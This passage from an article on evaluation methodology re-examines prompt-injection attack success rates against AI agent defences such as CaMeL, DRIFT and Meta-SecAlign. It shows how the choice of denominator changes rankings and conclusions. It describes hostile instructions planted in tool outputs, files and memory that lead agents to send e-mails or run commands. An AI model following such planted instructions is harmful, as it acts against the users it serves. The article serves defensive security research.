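| MELON | 35.4% | 17/38 = 44.7% | 25.9% | 22/83 = 26.5% | 26.7% | 12/40 = 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 17/48 = 35.4% | 43.5% | 37/85 = 43.5% | 35.6% | 16/45 = 35.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0/20 = 0.0% | not available | not available | 0.0% | 0/0, undefined |
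| DRIFT | 22.9% | 11/41 = 26.8% | 18.8% | 16/76 = 21.1% | 8.9% | 4/34 = 11.8% |

Under either counting method, every defence that has a rate has a lower one than the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, that no defence combines strong security with good performance on ordinary tasks, also holds under both methods.

The ranking is less stable. The effective rate is the net rate divided by the share of attacks that reached their position, so a defence with fewer successes can still have the higher effective rate if its share is lower by a larger proportion. On AppWorld, Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task around everything the agent reads, allowed 10 successes. DRIFT, which plans the agent's tool calls in advance and checks each one, allowed 11. Sandwiching had 91% as many successes but only 88% as many attacks that reached their position (36 against 41), so its effective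 rate is higher. On VitaBench, DRIFT swaps places with Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data. In both pairs the success counts differ by one attack, and every figure comes from one run, so neither order had much support.

PromptArmor, which deletes suspicious passages, ties with MELON on AppWorld by the net rate and is clearly ahead by the effective rate. But it is the only defence for which no attack on any benchmark was confirmed to have missed its position. All 178 attacks may have reached their positions, but missing records would give the same figures, because Wang and colleagues keep an attack in the denominator when they do not know whether it did.

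### Low rates from agents that seldom met the attack

Meta-SecAlign is a language model fine-tuned to keep the user's instructions separate from outside text. On AppWorld, 1 of 48 attacks succeeded, a net rate of 2.1%. But only 4 of the 48 reached their positions, so the success rate among those was 25%, with an upper bound of 75%.

Meta-SecAlign also uses a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, than the DeepSeek-V4-Flash used in the other rows. It scores 22.9% on AppWorld's ordinary tasks, against 82.5% for the undefended DeepSeek agent, and an agent that goes wrong early in a task will miss most of the attacks. On VitaBench, where 28 attacks reached their positions, it falls from first to fifth among seven defences. Wang and colleagues did not test the same Llama model without the fine-tuning, so neither rate can show what the fine-tuning contributes.

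None of the 48 attacks on CaMeL in AppWorld succeeded, but only 20 reached their positions. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the program often takes a different route from the harmless run that Wang and colleagues used to place the attacks. Counting only the 20 attacks that reached their positions gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the attack success rate, while counting all 48 would lower it to 6.1%.

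On Terminal-Bench, none of the 45 attacks reached its position under CaMeL. The net rate is therefore zero, and the effective rate, which counts only attacks that reach their position, is undefined (0/0). An agent that never started work would get the same net rate, and CaMeL scored zero on the ordinary tasks there. Counting all 45 attacks in the effective rate would give an upper bound of 6.4%, but these trials are consistent with any effective rate from 0% to 100%.

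### Reach, delivery and visibility

Even the effective rate can include trials in which the model never saw the attack. Wang and colleagues distinguish three events:

- An attack *reaches* its position when the agent's run produces the tool response that should carry it.
- *Delivery* also requires the toolkit to insert the hostile text without corrupting that response.
- *Visibility* requires the relevant model to receive the altered text.

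A trial is excluded from the denominator only if the run is confirmed not to have reached the position for the attack text. If the run reaches that position but the text fails a format check or a defence deletes it, the trial stays in and counts as an unsuccessful attack. Deletions should count because the defence caused them, but format failures are faults in the test.

The hostile text may not have reached CaMeL in all 20 AppWorld attacks, because the software connecting CaMeL to the benchmark can pass on the original structured result instead of the altered text. If the hostile text was visible in only 10 of the 20 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 13.9% to 25.9%.

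MetaPI calculates a third rate over only the attacks it could score. This excludes crashes, failed deliveries and cases where the harmless run already met the success criterion. For the undefended agent on Terminal-Bench, MetaPI could score 30 of the 45 attacks. The 20 successes are 44% of all attacks, 53% of those not confirmed as misses, and 67% of those it could score.

The net rate is safer for comparing defences, because the effective rate compares them on different attacks. But the net rate measures the success of an attacker who puts the hostile text where an agent happened to look in an earlier run. An attacker who knew where CaMeL usually looks could plant the text there. To estimate that attacker's success, testers would have to choose positions from harmless runs of the *defended* agent and rerun the attacks.

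The same problem affects claims about where in a task an agent is most vulnerable. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests 20 scenarios with hostile text at each of five depths, from the first tool call to the fifth. In ten scenarios, the attack worked only at the first depth. Many tasks may end before the agent reaches the later text, so this result may not mean that agents grow more resistant as they work. In one scenario whose ordinary task uses three tools in a row, the agent reached the text at the third depth without any extra calls, and the attack succeeded there.

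### Looking for exposure in the transcript

Some researchers check afterwards whether each run met the attack. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted several hazards at once in the apps around an agent's task and recorded which ones the agent read. These are averages over 16 models:

| Hazard | Runs that read it | Failures in all runs | Failures in runs that read it |
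|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from a person with no authority over the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Request to change an app outside the task | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |
| Instruction planted in a record | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |

Counting only the runs in which the agent read the text leaves the hazards in the same order but narrows the gap. Agents fell for the unauthorised person 2.4 times as often as for the planted instruction in those runs, compared with 3.6 times as often over all runs. Lia and Dipta also found that more capable models read more of the hazards, so a rate over all runs makes weaker models look safer than they are.

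In a second case, the order reverses. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed ActBench, an existing collection of agent runs. They compared attacks that arrived in an online service's response with attacks that arrived through local files, the agent's memory or its tool descriptions. They then searched each transcript for the injected text or a fragment of it.

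| Trials counted | Unsafe actions, service responses | Unsafe actions, local files |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,810/13,500 = 57.9% | 1,389/2,460 = 56.5% |
| Exposure located | 7,629/13,048 = 58.5% | 1,122/1,705 = 65.8% |
| Exposure not located | 181/452 = 40.0% | 267/755 = 35.4% |

Service responses look slightly more dangerous than local files over all trials, but local files look clearly more dangerous in trials where the search found the text. The second row drops failures as well as trials, unlike MetaPI's effective rate. The bottom row contains 448 unsafe actions, so trials labeled "exposure not located" could still fail. The agent may have encountered the text in a form the search missed, or acted unsafely for some other reason.

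The search can also count exposure that did not occur. For service responses, it accepted a match with any part of the field the attacker had altered, even words the attacker had left unchanged. For local files, it looked only for the altered passages. This difference may partly explain why it found exposure in 97% of service trials but only 69% of file trials.

Neither order is well established. The trials are 60 runs of each of 266 tasks, 225 with service responses and 41 with local files. If every run were independent, the gap of 1.4 percentage points over all trials would have a standard error of 1.1 points. The gap of 7.3 points in the other direction would have a standard error of 1.2 points and would look decisive. If all runs of a task ended the same way, both standard errors would be about 8 points. The actual standard errors lie between these extremes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make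 an adjusted comparison over all trials that accounts for the clustering of runs within tasks, the type of attack and the type of unsafe behaviour. They estimate that the odds of an unsafe action are 1.15 times as high with service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with a sizeable difference in either direction.

They declared the comparison unusable because the local-file trials fell short by 17. Before calculating any results, they had required the search to locate exposure in at least 70% of the trials of each kind. They also warn against a third way of counting, by share of all unsafe actions. Service responses accounted for 85% of those actions, but this doesn't show that they are riskier, because they also carried the attack in 85% of the tasks.

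A failure recorded when the agent never saw the attack can also be a scoring error. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a test suite in which 39 of 43 hostile texts never entered the material the agent read. The suite still counted all 43 scenarios as attacks, and an earlier report gave an attack success rate of 62.8% (27 of 43) against one model. At least 23 of those 27 successes must have come from scenarios in which the agent never read the hostile text. One reason is that the scorer counted any use of a tool the attacker wanted the agent to use, even when the user's own task required that tool. On 258 other attack runs, that rule gave a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 1.2% when Shaw also checked what the agent had used the tool to do.

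After the repairs, the same model reached the hostile text in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed it. The upper bound on its failure rate is 7.0% if only those 41 scenarios count and 6.7% if all 43 do, so the choice of denominator makes little difference here. Correcting only the denominator of the original test would have left the false successes in the numerator.

### What the DeepSeek Harness results allow

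DeepSeek Harness is an open-source framework for building agents. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, by Tencent's Zhuque Lab, does not separate attacks that the agent resisted from attacks that never reached it. If every refusal was a response to the attack, at most about 340 of the 14,560 attacks never reached the agent. Excluding them all raises the rule-based scorer's success rate from 5.6% (819 runs) to 5.8%. If no refusing agent had seen the attack, about 9,960 more runs would drop out, and the rate would be 819 in about 4,260, or 19%. This second case is very unlikely, since the users' requests were harmless and gave the agent little else to refuse, but the published totals do not rule it out.

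The correction is not possible for every comparison in the study. Attacks in real file formats succeeded more often than attacks in plain text (6.2% against 5.1%), but the table comparing them does not report refusals separately for each. The gap is even harder to interpret for instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which succeeded in 116 of 455 runs with files and in none of 455 with plain text. The study suggests that converting a file to plain text can remove the behaviour that determines whether an attack reaches the model. If the invisible text never reached the model in the plain-text runs, no attack could have succeeded, and the zero sets no upper bound on the success rate when the text does arrive. If the text did arrive, and the runs were independent, the upper bound is 0.66%. A count of the plain-text runs in which it arrived would show which case applies.

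Pooling two kinds of failure causes a larger distortion. Three of the 35 attack goals only required the agent to print a particular phrase, and the other 32 required a sensitive action, such as sending an e-mail or running a command. The study's second scorer, a language model, scored the attack as a full success in 35.7% of runs with the printing goals, 2.5% of runs with the action goals, and 5.3% of all runs.

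Each goal has 416 runs, so the three printing goals have only 1,248 runs, but they account for about 445 of the 772 successes. The 2.5% rate measures how often attacks cause a sensitive action. Attacks with other goals more than double the rate here because the scorer counts their successes, whereas they lowered the payment agent's rate. The assessment recommends reporting the two rates separately.

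### Outputs that nobody could classify

Agent researchers have published pairs of rates since at least 2024. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. Many agents produced output that the testers could not classify. It broke the required format, repeated the previous tool call or contained nothing of substance. The study calls such outputs invalid, and gives one success rate over all outputs and another over valid ones. These are the results for the plain version of the attack:

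| Agent | Valid outputs | Success over all outputs | Success over valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude 2 | 59.8% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1% | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |

For GPT-4, counting all outputs or only valid ones makes almost no difference to the success rate. Llama 2 13B has the lowest success rate of all 30 agents over all outputs and the fifth highest over valid ones. Its 50% rate over valid outputs comes from about 9 successes in 18, so it is also a poor estimate.

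Zhan and colleagues prefer the rate over valid outputs because they see invalid outputs as a sign of incapacity rather than resistance. Stronger models did produce valid outputs more often. But Llama 2 13B gave valid output in every harmless case, so the hostile text must have caused nearly all of its invalid outputs. A refusal in ordinary prose would also break the format and count as invalid. Counting only valid outputs therefore selects trials by how the agent reacted to the attack, as counting only completed tasks did when Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M2.7.

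InjecAgent avoids counting trials in which the agent never received the attack, because each case begins after the tool has returned the hostile text. Before running the attacks, Zhan and colleagues found that about 30% of the attacker's instructions lacked a detail that the harmful tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. An agent that stopped to ask for the detail would have looked resistant. The researchers added the missing details instead of excluding those cases.

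In a two-stage attack, the agent first saves hostile text and later acts on it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, measures the stages separately. Where the first stage did not always work, the testers put the hostile text into the agent's files themselves before the second stage, so that every run began with it. The second-stage rate therefore covers a fixed set of runs, not just those where the first stage had succeeded. If an agent saves the text in 40% of attempts and acts on it in 50% of the runs where testers planted it, the whole attack should succeed about 20% of the time. This estimate will be off if the texts an agent tends to save are also the ones it tends to act on.

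### Conclusions under a different denominator

In this table, "survives" means only that the conclusion stays the same under the other count. The conclusion can still be weak for other reasons, such as small samples.

| Conclusion | Change of denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tested defence is both secure and useful (Wang and colleagues) | All attacks → attacks not confirmed as misses | Survives |
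| Sandwiching is safer than DRIFT on AppWorld (Wang and colleagues) | Same | Reverses, with one attack between them |
| Meta-SecAlign is the safest defence on VitaBench (Wang and colleagues) | Same | Fails; it drops to fifth of seven |
| CaMeL resists attacks on Terminal-Bench (Wang and colleagues) | Same | Fails; no trials remain |
| Unauthorised people mislead agents more often than planted instructions do (Lia and Dipta) | All runs → runs that read the text | Survives, with a smaller gap |
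| Service responses are riskier than local files (Pakhomov and Nijkamp) | All trials → trials with located exposure | Reverses; neither order is reliable |
| About 6% of attacks on DeepSeek Harness fully succeed (*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*) | All runs → runs where the attack arrived | Survives if refusing agents had seen the attack |
| About 5% of attacks on DeepSeek Harness cause a sensitive action (*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*) | All goals → goals that require an action | Fails; the rate is 2.5% |
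| Attacks on GPT-4 succeed nearly a quarter of the time (Zhan and colleagues) | All outputs → valid outputs | Survives |
| Llama 2 13B is the most resistant of 30 agents (Zhan and colleagues) | Same | Fails; it becomes the fifth most vulnerable |
| MiniMax-M2.7 is safer than GPT-5.5 (Jin and colleagues) | All cases → completed tasks | Reverses, possibly by chance |
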